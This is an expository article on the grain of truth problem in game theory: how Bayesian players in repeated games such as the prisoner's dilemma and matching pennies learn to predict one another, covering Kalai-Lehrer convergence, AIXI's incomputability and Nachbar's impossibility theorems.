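# The Grain of Truth Problem: Universal Agents That Must Predict One Another

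## What it means for a prior to contain a grain of truth

The grain of truth problem arises in game theory and in the theory of learning agents. It concerns players who meet repeatedly, do not know one another's strategies, and learn them by Bayesian reasoning. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to what the others might do, and revises those probabilities as play goes on. A player can learn only what its prior leaves possible. The problem is to find a large class of strategies such that players whose beliefs range over the class, and who respond to those beliefs as well as they can, always play strategies from the class themselves.

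The problem goes back to *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which proved that Bayesian players whose beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen come to predict one another and play close to an equilibrium. For over twenty years, the only classes known to contain a grain of truth were toy examples. Then *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructed a very large one using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

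### Repeated games and best responses

In a repeated game, the same players play a one-round game infinitely many times. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are one possible set of payoffs, with the player's own payoff first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
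| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. When the game is repeated, defecting may not be the better choice, because a move in one round can affect the opponent's moves in later rounds. A strategy, called a "policy" in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives a probability for each next action after every history of play. Examples are "always defect" and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

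To compare infinite streams of payoffs, game theorists discount them by multiplying a payoff that arrives *k* rounds from now by δ^*k*, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1/2, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. A player who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff against given opponents, and an ε-best response comes within ε of the highest. If every player's strategy is a best response to the others', the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If each is an ε-best response, they form an ε-Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, and so are two players who always defect. The definition doesn't explain how a player would find out which of these two equilibria it is in, but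 Bayesian learning might.

### One player's view of the game

To a player facing tit-for-tat, the game and the opponent together act as a single environment with two actions. If the player cooperated last round, cooperating now yields 3 and defecting yields 4. If it defected last round, the same actions yield 0 and 1. The player cannot tell from its experience which parts of this pattern come from the rules of the game and which from the opponent's strategy.

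Leike and colleagues give the general construction, which they call the player's subjective environment. A game with several players is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and every player's current action, and gives probabilities for what each player will observe and earn next. Each player sees only its own actions, observations and payoffs. Combining the game with the other players' strategies, and summing over whatever the remaining player cannot see, produces an ordinary one-player environment, which gives the probability of the player's next observation and payoff from its own history and next action. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove that this environment does not depend on the player's own strategy, so the player can change its behaviour and still face the same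 environment. Learning about opponents therefore becomes a case of learning about an unknown environment, for which much theory already exists.

### What a prior weight of one eighth is worth

A Bayesian player starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior weight for each. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, called the mixture. After each round it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

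Suppose an opponent always cooperates. The player gives this hypothesis weight 1/8 and gives weight 7/8 to the hypothesis that the opponent tosses a fair coin every round. Before the first round, the player expects cooperation with probability 1/8 + 7/16 = 9/16. After the opponent cooperates three times, the weight on the true hypothesis rises to 8/15, and after ten times it exceeds 0.99.

There is a general bound behind this. Statisticians score a probabilistic forecast by its log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then occurred. Let *w* be the prior weight on the opponent's true strategy. The mixture's probability for any history is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of those terms is *w* times the probability under the true strategy. Hence

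mixture's probability of the history ≥ *w* × true probability of the history.

Taking logarithms shows that the player's total log-loss is at most ln(1/*w*) more than that of a forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy from the start. For *w* = 1/8 the bound is ln 8, about 2.08 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The bound holds for any number of rounds, even infinitely many, so over a thousand rounds the excess averages at most about 0.002 nats a round. In the coin-tosser example, the excess reaches 2.07 nats after ten rounds and approaches ln 8 from below.

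*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) derives a more concrete form of the bound for an opponent who does not randomise. Suppose the player always guesses the move it thinks most likely. When it guesses wrong, it gave the actual move a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the history falls by at least half. Since that probability can never fall below 1/8, the player guesses wrong at most three times over the whole game.

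The guarantee covers only the play that takes place. A player may predict its opponent perfectly and still hold mistaken beliefs about how the opponent would respond to moves the player never makes.

### Dominance and absolute continuity

The inequality above is an instance of dominance. A belief dominates a strategy if it assigns every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the strategy assigns it. A mixture dominates each hypothesis to which it gives positive weight. Some writers use "grain of truth" to mean only that a belief dominates the true strategy.

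Absolute continuity, a weaker condition than a grain of truth, is enough for learning. It requires that any event with positive probability under the true play also has positive probability under the player's beliefs. This includes events that concern the whole infinite course of play, so it is not enough for the player to consider every finite history possible. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability 2/3 in each round, independently, while the player is certain that the probability is 1/3. The player considers every finite history possible, but is sure that in the long run the opponent will defect in most rounds. In fact, with probability one, the opponent will cooperate in most rounds. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and because the player holds only one hypothesis, it keeps forecasting 1/3 forever.

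Leike also gives a case where absolute continuity holds but dominance fails. An opponent cooperates with probability 2/3 until it first defects, and from then on tosses a fair coin. The player expects a fair coin from the start. The probability the player assigns to a run of *t* cooperative moves is (3/4)^*t* of the true probability. This ratio shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so no fixed positive fraction works for every run, and dominance fails. But with probability one the run eventually ends, and after that the player's beliefs are exactly right, so absolute continuity holds. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that under absolute continuity the player's beliefs about the entire future converge to the truth with probability one.

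### Why the best response escapes the class

So far, the opponent has had a fixed strategy that the player must find. A problem arises when the opponent is also a Bayesian player who best-responds to its own beliefs. To predict each other, both players must give some weight to the strategies that this reasoning produces, but neither player's prior may include them.

With the payoffs in the table and δ = 1/2, a player who believes that its opponent is equally likely to always defect or to play tit-for-tat has an expected payoff of 3.5 from playing either strategy itself. It can do better by probing, which means defecting in the first round, then cooperating forever if the opponent cooperated in that round and defecting forever if not. Probing earns 5.5 against tit-for-tat and 2 against the constant defector, an average of 3.75. It is the best response to the player's belief, but it is not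 one of the two strategies in the player's prior.

If probing is added to the class, the class still does not contain its best response. An opponent who opens with a defection may now be a prober, who will cooperate unconditionally from the second round on with anyone who cooperated in the first. With a weight of 1/3 on each of the three strategies, the best response exploits this by cooperating first and then repeating the opponent's opening move forever. Its expected payoff is about 3.67, compared with 3.5 for tit-for-tat, the best of the three strategies in the class.

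*New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor and Fallenstein worked, describes the same regress in general terms. The opponent's best policy is usually not on the list, and adding it produces a new best policy that is not on the list either. Leike and colleagues call this typical, though a few small classes escape it, including a family of unforgiving strategies for the prisoner's dilemma.

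### The weak and the strong property

Wyeth and colleagues formalize the requirement in two definitions. Each sets a condition on a class of strategies and a class of games, and the condition must hold for every player, every game and every choice of opponents' strategies from those classes.

The weak version, called simply the grain of truth property, requires that the player's actual subjective environment be absolutely continuous with respect to its beliefs, and that some best response to those beliefs belong to the class of strategies. The strong version has the same condition on best responses, but requires the actual subjective environment to be one of the player's hypotheses, with positive prior weight. The strong property implies the weak one because positive weight gives dominance, which in turn gives absolute continuity. The weak property is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's convergence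 theorem, in which the players know the game. When the players must also learn the game, Wyeth and colleagues need the strong property, and they replace the best response with a strategy that acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time.

The word "some" in the definition means that the class needs to contain at least one best response, not all of them, when a player is indifferent between two actions and so has many.

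The requirement on best responses can be met trivially. Take any Nash equilibrium of a known game, and let each player's class contain only that player's equilibrium strategy. Every player is then certain of the others' true strategies from the start, and each player's class contains a best response. But nobody learns anything, and the construction assumes the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

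The class of all strategies is at the other extreme. It contains every best response but has no usable prior, because it is uncountable and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many strategies. No other belief can dominate every strategy either. For any belief about an opponent with two actions, consider an opponent who in each round takes the action with the lower probability under that belief. The belief gives *t* rounds of actual play a probability of at most 1/2^*t*, so it does not dominate this opponent. The player's log-loss is at least ln 2 per round, so within three rounds it reaches ln 8, the most that a prior weight of 1/8 would have allowed in total.

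### AIXI and its twin

A natural choice between the two extremes is to admit everything that a computer program can do. A prior over all programs exists because there are only countably many of them. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter, has hypotheses of this kind. It is a Bayesian player whose mixture covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and it always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under that mixture. The mixture includes every computable environment, so it is broad enough for a single agent in a computable world.

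AIXI itself, however, is not computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Another program could then compute an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every round after the first deviation. This environment is among AIXI's hypotheses. If AIXI follows its own policy, it receives 0 every time and learns to expect 0 from continuing. But the environment has predicted every reward with certainty, so its weight never drops below its prior value, and AIXI's expected reward for deviating stays above a fixed positive number. Since AIXI maximises expected reward, it would eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

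When two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's subjective environment, and no program can approximate that environment from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the true environment is missing from the hypotheses, so no analysis that assumes its presence applies. One AIXI might still predict the other fairly well, but the ln(1/*w*) bound doesn't guarantee this, because the true environment has no prior weight *w*.

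Giving the hypotheses more computing power does not remove the difficulty. MIRI considers a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop. With it, an agent can predict every ordinary program. But it cannot in general predict another program that also has a halting oracle, because that program could find out what the agent expects of it and do the opposite.

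## Grim-trigger players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A few small classes of strategies do contain their own best responses, and Kalai and Lehrer used one of them, from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to illustrate their theorem. The strategy *g_t* cooperates before round *t* and defects from round *t* on, but if either player defects earlier, it defects forever after that. Thus *g_1* defects from the start. The class also includes *g_∞*, usually called grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever.

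The payoffs are still 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier table, but the discount factor is now 0.9. A payoff of 1 in every round is therefore worth 10 in total, and a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30.

### Why the best response stays in the class

After either side defects, every strategy in the class defects in all later rounds, regardless of what its opponent does. Cooperating then earns 0 a round and defecting earns 1. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies therefore defects in every later round, whatever probability it gives each one.

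Before any defection, the only possible history is mutual cooperation in every round. The player therefore only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Each possible decision corresponds to some *g_t* or to *g_∞*, so the class contains a best response to every belief over it. Leike and colleagues note that this no longer holds if tit-for-tat is added. A player who has defected might then be able to win back the opponent's cooperation, but no strategy in the class attempts this.

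The best date depends on the belief. A player who is certain of facing *g_5* does best to defect one round ahead of it, in round 4. More generally, suppose a player who is about to defect considers waiting one more round. Waiting costs 1 point now, because cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting in the same round. It brings a gain only if the opponent cooperates both in this round and in the next, when the player can collect 4 instead of 1. Those 3 extra points arrive one round later, so they are worth 2.7. Waiting pays if

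2.7 × (probability that the opponent cooperates in both rounds) > 1,

which means that this probability must exceed about 0.37.

Now suppose the player believes that an opponent who has cooperated so far has the same probability *q* of defecting in each round. Waiting is better than defecting at once if (1 − *q*)² > 0.37, which holds when *q* is below about 0.39. The player faces the same choice in every later round, so if *q* is below this threshold, the best response is to cooperate forever. If *q* is above it, the best response is to defect at once.

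### A prior that gives "never" no weight

A constant chance of 10% corresponds to prior weights of 0.1 on *g_1*, 0.09 on *g_2*, 0.081 on *g_3* and so on. These weights sum to one, so *g_∞* has weight zero. A player with this prior expects a payoff of about 18.9 from cooperating forever and 12.7 from defecting at once, so it cooperates even though it is certain that its opponent will eventually defect.

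If both players hold this prior, both play *g_∞* and neither ever defects. Each round of cooperation eliminates one more hypothesis, and Bayes' rule rescales the remaining weights to the original pattern, moved one round later. After a thousand rounds of cooperation, each player still assigns probability 10% to a defection in the next round.

The best response belongs to the class here, but neither prior gives it positive weight, so the strong grain of truth property of Wyeth and colleagues fails. Absolute continuity also fails, because the event "nobody ever defects" has probability one under actual play and probability zero under each player's belief, even though the belief gives a positive probability, 0.9^*n*, to any *n* rounds of cooperation.

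Suppose instead that each player puts half its prior on *g_∞* and spreads the other half over the dates in the same proportions as before. Cooperating forever is still the best response, and the players' forecasts improve as follows.

| Rounds of cooperation so far | Expected chance of defection next round | Expected chance that the opponent ever defects first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 26% |
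| 20 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The players reach an equilibrium with either prior, because grim trigger is a best response to itself at this discount factor. The bad prior harms only their predictions here, but in other games, persistent errors like this one can also keep play away from equilibrium.

### The 1993 theorem

The theorem concerns a repeated game with finitely many players, finitely many actions and discounted payoffs. It makes four assumptions.

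- Each player knows its own payoffs. It need not know anyone else's.
- Monitoring is perfect, so every player sees every action that anyone takes.
- Each player holds a belief about every opponent's strategy and plays an exact best response to these beliefs in the repeated game as a whole.
- The actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs.

A belief spread over several strategies counts here as one randomising strategy that gives the same probabilities. In the last example, the prior without weight on "never" is equivalent to an opponent who has a 10% chance of starting to defect in each round. A 1990 version of the paper covered two players and assumed that each gave positive probability to the other's strategy. The 1993 version replaced this assumption with absolute continuity.

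Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, restates the conclusion precisely. With probability one, for every ε > 0 there is a round *T* such that, from any round after *T*, the distribution of the remaining play lies within ε of the distribution produced by some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer say that the players "play ε-like" an ε-equilibrium. Levy measures the distance between two distributions as twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If ε is 0.01, the two distributions' probabilities for any event in the remaining play differ by at most 0.005, even if the event depends on infinitely many rounds.

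Playing ε-like an equilibrium constrains only what the players do along the path of play, so their strategies may differ from the equilibrium strategies after histories that never occur. Play also need not settle on one equilibrium. Levy points out that the players may rotate among several, so that play after one round resembles one equilibrium and play after a later round resembles another.

The theorem concerns equilibria of the repeated game. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem also allows players to end up cooperating forever. Levy contrasts this with Jordan's 1991 work, which showed convergence to equilibria of the one-round game under other assumptions.

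### How beliefs merge with the truth

The proof starts from a 1962 result of Blackwell and Dubins, often called the merging of opinions. The argument uses the ratio of the true probability of the history so far to the probability that the player's belief gave it. If absolute continuity holds, this ratio converges with probability one to a finite positive number. Once it has nearly converged, later events barely change it, so the true distribution and the belief must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

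When the opponent never defects, the ratio for the player who puts half its prior on *g_∞* starts at 1, reaches 1.48 after ten rounds and approaches 2. Dividing the ratio by 2 gives the probability that the player assigns to the opponent cooperating forever, which is 74% after ten rounds. For the player who gives no weight to the opponent never defecting, the ratio after *n* rounds is 1/0.9^*n*, which grows without bound.

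In the table above, after ten rounds the player is wrong by only 2.6 percentage points about the next round, but by 26 points about whether the opponent will ever defect. Merging guarantees that both errors go to zero over time.

Absolute continuity is a one-way condition, so a player may consider possible some things that will never happen, such as the finite dates in the example. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if neither of two forecasters rules out anything the other considers possible, both are sure in advance that their forecasts will merge.

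### From accurate beliefs to equilibrium play

Players can forecast the actual play accurately even if their strategies are not an equilibrium. For example, two players might both cooperate unconditionally while each is certain that the other plays grim trigger. Cooperating forever is a best response to that belief and earns 30, and nothing either player observes will contradict the belief. But either could earn 40 by defecting in every round, because the other would never retaliate, so their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

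Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium. Each player best-responds to its beliefs, which are correct about the play that takes place but may be wrong about what would follow a deviation. Once merging is well under way, the beliefs are approximately correct, and the players are in an approximate subjective equilibrium.

The second step of the proof is to find a real equilibrium with almost the same play. This step keeps each player's behaviour along the actual path and changes what happens off it. If one player departs from the path, the others now respond as that player believed they would. In the example, both players become grim-trigger players, who respond to a defection by defecting forever. They still cooperate in every round, but now neither could gain by deviating.

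The same reasoning works in general. A player who considers deviating faces exactly the responses it expected, and it already chose its strategy as the best one given those responses. Perfect monitoring matters because the others can respond to a deviation only if they notice it and know who made it. When beliefs about the actual path are slightly wrong, a small gain from deviating may remain, and the result is an ε-equilibrium.

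### Long games with a last round

The theorem depends on the game never ending. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, showed that the same condition does not lead to approximate equilibrium play in games with a long but finite horizon.

In a finite game, absolute continuity requires only that players never give probability zero to something that then happens, so that they can always apply Bayes' rule. Even grim-trigger players can violate this condition. If two of them are each certain that the other is *g_5*, both defect in round 4, and each sees a move it had thought impossible. Otherwise the condition holds automatically, because the players have no infinite future to predict.

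Absolute continuity guarantees little for the player who gives "never" no weight. In a game of a thousand rounds, this player's belief gives uninterrupted cooperation a probability of about 10^−46. Absolute continuity holds because that probability is positive, but the player still expects a defection with probability 10% in every round.

A fixed prior weight on the truth works better. For the player who puts half its prior on *g_∞*, the ln(1/*w*) bound limits the total excess log-loss to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many rounds the game has. Sandroni (1998) proposed a condition called asymptotic continuity as a general fix in *Does rational learning lead to Nash equilibrium in finitely repeated games?* The condition is equivalent to absolute continuity in infinitely repeated games, and it also ensures convergence in long finite games.

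### Approximate equilibria that never become exact

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also approach the exact equilibria of the repeated game. More than twenty years later, Levy showed that it need not. In his example, the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and every player best-responds to them. Yet after every round, the distribution of the remaining play is mutually singular with that of each exact equilibrium, meaning that some set of infinite histories has probability one under the actual play and zero under that equilibrium.

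The game has six players, each choosing L or R. Two of them, C and D, play a coordination game with each other in which each gets 2 if both choose L, 1 if both choose R, and 0 if their choices differ. The other four are followers, whose payoffs depend on C, D and one another. When D plays L, each follower gets 2 for playing L and 0 for playing R.

When D plays R, a follower gets a payoff of 0 for playing R. Its payoff for playing L is the probability that C plays L, minus the product of the amounts by which the other three followers' probabilities of playing L exceed one half. If C plays R with probability 1 and every follower tosses a fair coin, both actions give a follower 0. Each follower is then indifferent, and the coin tosses are part of an equilibrium.

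Suppose the followers mistakenly believe that C plays L with a small probability δ³. If each follower plays L with probability 1/2 + δ, the product is also δ³, so the two terms cancel and every follower is again indifferent. A small error in belief thus supports a larger shift in behaviour. With δ = 0.1, a mistaken probability of 0.1% supports a shift from 50% to 60% in each follower's probability of playing L.

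The players reach such an R-round repeatedly, and δ shrinks each time. Levy chooses the rate so that the sum of the δ³ is finite but the sum of the δ² is infinite, as when δ is proportional to 1/√*n* in the *n*th R-round. Because the first sum is finite, the followers give positive probability to the truth that C never plays L in these rounds. Because the second is infinite, the evidence of bias in the followers' coins grows without limit, so anyone who saw the whole infinite play could tell these coins from fair ones with certainty.

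A repeated game can have equilibria in which players accept a loss in one round for the sake of later rewards. To exclude these, Levy separates the R-rounds with longer and longer stretches in which everyone plays L, the outcome that all six players prefer. Any later reward or punishment is then so far in the future that discounting makes it negligible. In an exact equilibrium, play in each R-round must therefore be very close to an equilibrium of the one-round game, and the followers could not keep the same bias because they would no longer be wrong about C.

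This does not contradict the 1993 theorem. As δ shrinks, the followers lose less from their mistakes, so their play stays close to that of ε-equilibria for ever smaller ε. Kalai and Lehrer also proved that play approaches exact equilibria when compared over only a fixed number of rounds ahead. Players' short-run predictions may therefore look like those of an exact equilibrium even though their long-run predictions never do. Levy notes that his example relies on very specially chosen payoffs, and he leaves open whether play converges to exact equilibria in typical games or in two-player games.

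### Whether the players must already agree

The most persistent objection to the theorem is about where suitable beliefs would come from. Sandroni and Werlang describe absolute continuity as a "coordination assumption" on beliefs and optimal strategies. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of convergence that shows more clearly what absolute continuity contributes, and they thought it cast doubt on the result's relevance. Their published paper, *The role of absolute continuity in "merging of opinions" and "rational learning"* (1999), takes up the same question. Levy cites their work for the complaints that absolute continuity demands too much coordination and holds only in exceptional cases.

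Coordination fails easily in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann puts half her prior on *g_∞* and half on the dates, as before. Bob assigns probability 3/4 to his opponent always defecting and 1/4 to his opponent playing tit-for-tat. His best response is again to probe with an opening defection, which has an expected payoff of 14.58, compared with 14.25 for playing tit-for-tat.

In round 1, Ann cooperates and Bob defects. In round 2, Ann defects, as every strategy in her class would, and Bob cooperates, which she had thought impossible after a defection. Bob is now certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, so in round 3 he expects her to copy his cooperation. She defects again, which he had thought impossible. Both players reason correctly from their priors, yet both priors fail within three rounds, so rationality alone can't provide the agreement that the theorem requires.

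Kalai and Lehrer answer with a corollary about games in which players don't know one another's payoffs. Suppose each player's type is drawn independently from a list, with known positive probabilities, and each player's payoffs depend on its own type. If the players are in an equilibrium of this larger game, each knows what every type of opponent would do. Each therefore gives the opponent's actual strategy at least the probability of the opponent's actual type, so its beliefs contain a grain of truth from the start. The players will then eventually play an approximate equilibrium of the real game, as if they had always known one another's payoffs. Levy gives sequential auctions, bargaining, wars of attrition and competition between firms with unknown costs as examples.

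The corollary makes the condition plausible in an important family of games, but the players coordinate because they are assumed to be in an equilibrium of the larger game already. The theorem still assumes less than Nash equilibrium, in which the players' beliefs about one another are correct from the first round.

Sandroni (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives a different reason to accept the assumption. He identifies almost absolute continuity as a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence. He also argues that assuming full absolute continuity rules out little observable behaviour, since it excludes nothing that is consistent with equilibrium in the long run. On this view, the assumption restricts players' beliefs much more than their observable behaviour.

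Another option is to relax the Bayesian reasoning. In the Oxford working paper *Almost-rational learning of Nash equilibrium without absolute continuity*, players start without a grain of truth but have an arbitrarily small probability of revising beliefs that perform badly. The process converges in probability to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A player who has forecast a 10% chance of defection through a thousand rounds of cooperation could then abandon its prior, which Bayes' rule never allows.

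This leaves open how broad a class of beliefs can meet the original condition. The grim-trigger class meets it by leaving out nearly every strategy a player might want to consider, including tit-for-tat. John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved impossibility theorems that limit what such a class can contain or achieve. Reflective oracles later made a far larger class possible.

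## Matching pennies and the impossibility theorems

Two grim-trigger players can settle into a routine that each wants the other to predict, but matching pennies has no such routine. Two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, simultaneously choose heads (H) or tails (T). The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the choices agree and loses a point to the mismatcher if they differ. The matcher's payoff comes first in the table.

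| | Mismatcher plays H | Mismatcher plays T |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher plays T** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose the matcher plays H with probability *p*. The mismatcher then expects 2*p* − 1 from T and 1 − 2*p* from H. If *p* is above 1/2, the mismatcher's best response is to play T for certain, and the matcher would then do better to switch to T. If *p* is below 1/2, the same reasoning applies with H and T exchanged. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither player has a reason to change, is therefore for both to toss fair coins. The repeated game also has a single Nash equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, in which both players toss a fair coin in every round after every history. Each player expects a total payoff of 0, because tossing a fair coin every round gives that expected payoff against any opponent.

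A player whose opponent can predict its moves loses every round, so it needs to randomise. But a Bayesian player never has to randomise to maximise its expected payoff. Suppose the matcher thinks its opponent will play H next round with probability 0.51. H then earns 0.02 on average, T loses 0.02 and a coin toss earns 0, so the matcher plays H for certain. If the probability is exactly 0.5, a coin toss does only as well as H or T. Even when players look ahead to later rounds, any belief has a best response that is a pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. If both players used pure strategies and could predict each other, the losing player would foresee its losses and change its strategy.

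### Three strategies, none of them a best response

John Nachbar, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, proved a theorem about this conflict in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). He showed that in many repeated games, if players best-respond to beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense, each will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. His 1996 working paper of the same title illustrates the problem with a class of three strategies for matching pennies: tossing a fair coin in every round, always playing H, and always playing T.

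Suppose each player gives each of the three strategies in the class a weight of 1/3, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the mismatcher opens with H, the matcher drops "always T", raises its weight on "always H" to 2/3, and expects H in the next round with probability 5/6. The matcher's best response is therefore to repeat the mismatcher's opening move in every round from the second on. This has an expected payoff of 2/3 in each of those rounds, for a discounted total of 6. Each strategy in the class has an expected payoff of 0, so none is a best response.

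The mismatcher reasons in the same way, and from the second round on it plays the opposite of the matcher's opening move. Suppose both players open with H. The matcher wins the first round, but after that it always plays H and the mismatcher always plays T, so the matcher loses every later round. After seeing H and then T, the matcher rules out both constant strategies and becomes certain that its opponent is tossing a coin. No run of tails can change this belief, because its prior assigned zero probability to "H once, then always T".

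Whatever the opening moves, the player who wins the first round loses all the others. In the second round, the winner of the first expects the opponent to repeat its opening move with probability 5/6, and from the third round on its forecast is always 50%. The same combination of moves occurs in every round after the first, whereas in equilibrium each of the four combinations would appear in about a quarter of the rounds.

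If both players tossed coins forever, their beliefs would contain a grain of truth, because each player gives coin tossing a weight of 1/3. But coin tossing is a best response only for a player who gives no weight to "always H" or "always T", so the players would have to be in equilibrium before the first round.

### The conditions of the theorem

Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (a 2003 discussion paper, published in final form in 2005) gives the more general version of the theorem. It covers two players with finitely many actions, discounted payoffs and perfect monitoring. Each player has a class of strategies representing what the opponent considers possible. Nachbar asks whether any beliefs allow these classes to meet all of the following conditions.

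- Learnability: whenever both players use strategies from the classes, each player's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate. A player may still forecast badly in some rounds, as long as their share of all rounds shrinks to zero.
- Consistency: for every ε > 0, each player's class contains an ε-best response to that player's belief. The strategy must remain within ε of the best after every history that the player thinks possible, as well as at the start.
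- Purity: for every randomising strategy, the class contains a pure version of it, which after each history picks one of the actions that the original might have picked. The original must give that action a probability above some fixed minimum, which is the same for the whole class.
- Caution and symmetry: take any pure strategy in one player's class and any rule for translating that player's actions into the opponent's. The opponent's class contains a strategy that plays the translated action in nearly every round when the two strategies meet.

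Nachbar treats purity as part of caution and symmetry. He motivates the conditions by what a prudent player would consider possible. A player that thinks its opponent may be running a certain program should also allow for the same program with H and T exchanged, since the change takes only a few lines of code. It should also allow that its opponent may be able to construct the same kinds of strategy as it can.

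Under the theorem, classes that are learnable and satisfy purity, caution and symmetry are not consistent, whatever the players believe. If neither player has a weakly dominant action (one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does), the result holds for players who discount the future heavily enough. It holds for every discount factor below 1 if, in addition, the best payoff a player can guarantee with one fixed action is lower than its minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold a player to when that player knows the opponent's probabilities and responds as well as possible. In matching pennies, the best guaranteed payoff is −1 and the minmax payoff is 0. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also meet both conditions.

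The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is a dominant action and guarantees 1, which is also the minmax payoff. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the existence of the grim-trigger class.

In matching pennies, familiar classes of strategies each violate at least one condition.

| Each player's class | Learnable | Consistent | Purity, caution and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
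| Fair coin tossing only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coin tossing, "always H", "always T" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Playing H with any fixed probability in every round | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every pure strategy that a program can carry out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every strategy | No | Yes | Yes |

### The evil twin

The proof uses a strategy that Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any pure strategy *s* in the matcher's class in matching pennies, caution and symmetry imply that the mismatcher's class contains a strategy that plays the opposite of *s* after each history. When the two strategies play each other, the matcher loses nearly every round. For simplicity, suppose it loses every round.

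Because the evil twin belongs to the class, learnability implies that the matcher would eventually learn to forecast the twin's moves. Suppose that after some history the matcher gives probability 95% to the moves the evil twin will actually make over the next 20 rounds. If the matcher continues with *s*, it expects to lose all 20 rounds with that probability. Even if it would otherwise win all 20, and would win every later round in either case, its expected payoff with a discount factor of 0.9 is about −6.7, while tossing a coin each round would give 0. The strategy *s* is therefore far from a best response after this history.

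The argument holds even if the mismatcher never plays the evil twin, as long as the matcher's belief leaves the evil twin possible, because a best response must remain one after every history that the player considers possible. Since the argument applies to any *s*, the matcher's class contains no pure best response to its belief.

Purity extends the argument to strategies that randomise. Suppose a randomising strategy is within ε of the best after every possible history, and its pure version only picks actions that the original plays with probability above ξ. Nachbar shows that the pure version is then within ε/((1 − δ)ξ) of the best. With δ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.4, this is 25ε. But the pure version has an evil twin, and after some history the pure version falls 6.7 short of the best. The randomising strategy must therefore fall short by more than a quarter of a point after some history that the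 player thinks possible.

In games where both players want their choices to differ, a strategy's evil twin may be an exact copy of it. Nachbar's example is a version of the game of chicken.

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays X** | 0, 0 | 10, 9 |
| **Row plays Y** | 9, 10 | 1, 1 |

When a pure strategy meets itself in this game, both players always make the same move and earn at most 1 a round, although either could earn at least 9 by switching moves. If a player could learn to predict an opponent that uses its own strategy, that strategy would no longer be a best response. Yet it seems reasonable for a player to consider such an opponent possible. Nachbar concludes that players must be naive about their opponents to some degree.

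### What the 2005 version adds

The 1997 theorem relies on neutrality, a condition on a rule that assigns classes of strategies to all games at once. The rule must ignore payoffs, treat all players alike and all actions alike, and allow any relabelling of a player's moves. It also must not shrink a player's class when the player gains new actions, and it must include a pure version of each randomising strategy. The 2005 version constrains only the two classes in the game at hand. It also covers somewhat more games and uses a weaker standard of learning than the 1997 version, which requires accurate forecasts in every sufficiently late round.

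A larger change concerns players who both randomise and settle for nearly optimal payoffs. Nachbar's 1997 proof used the fact that if a randomising strategy is an exact best response, so is every pure strategy that always picks one of its possible actions. This is false for ε-best responses. A player who makes a bad move with probability 0.001 in each round loses very little, but a pure strategy that makes the bad move every time loses a lot. So players with limited abilities might have escaped the theorem by randomising. Nachbar had ruled this out only in particular cases, such as impatient players whose classes contain every strategy that a program can carry out with coin tosses.

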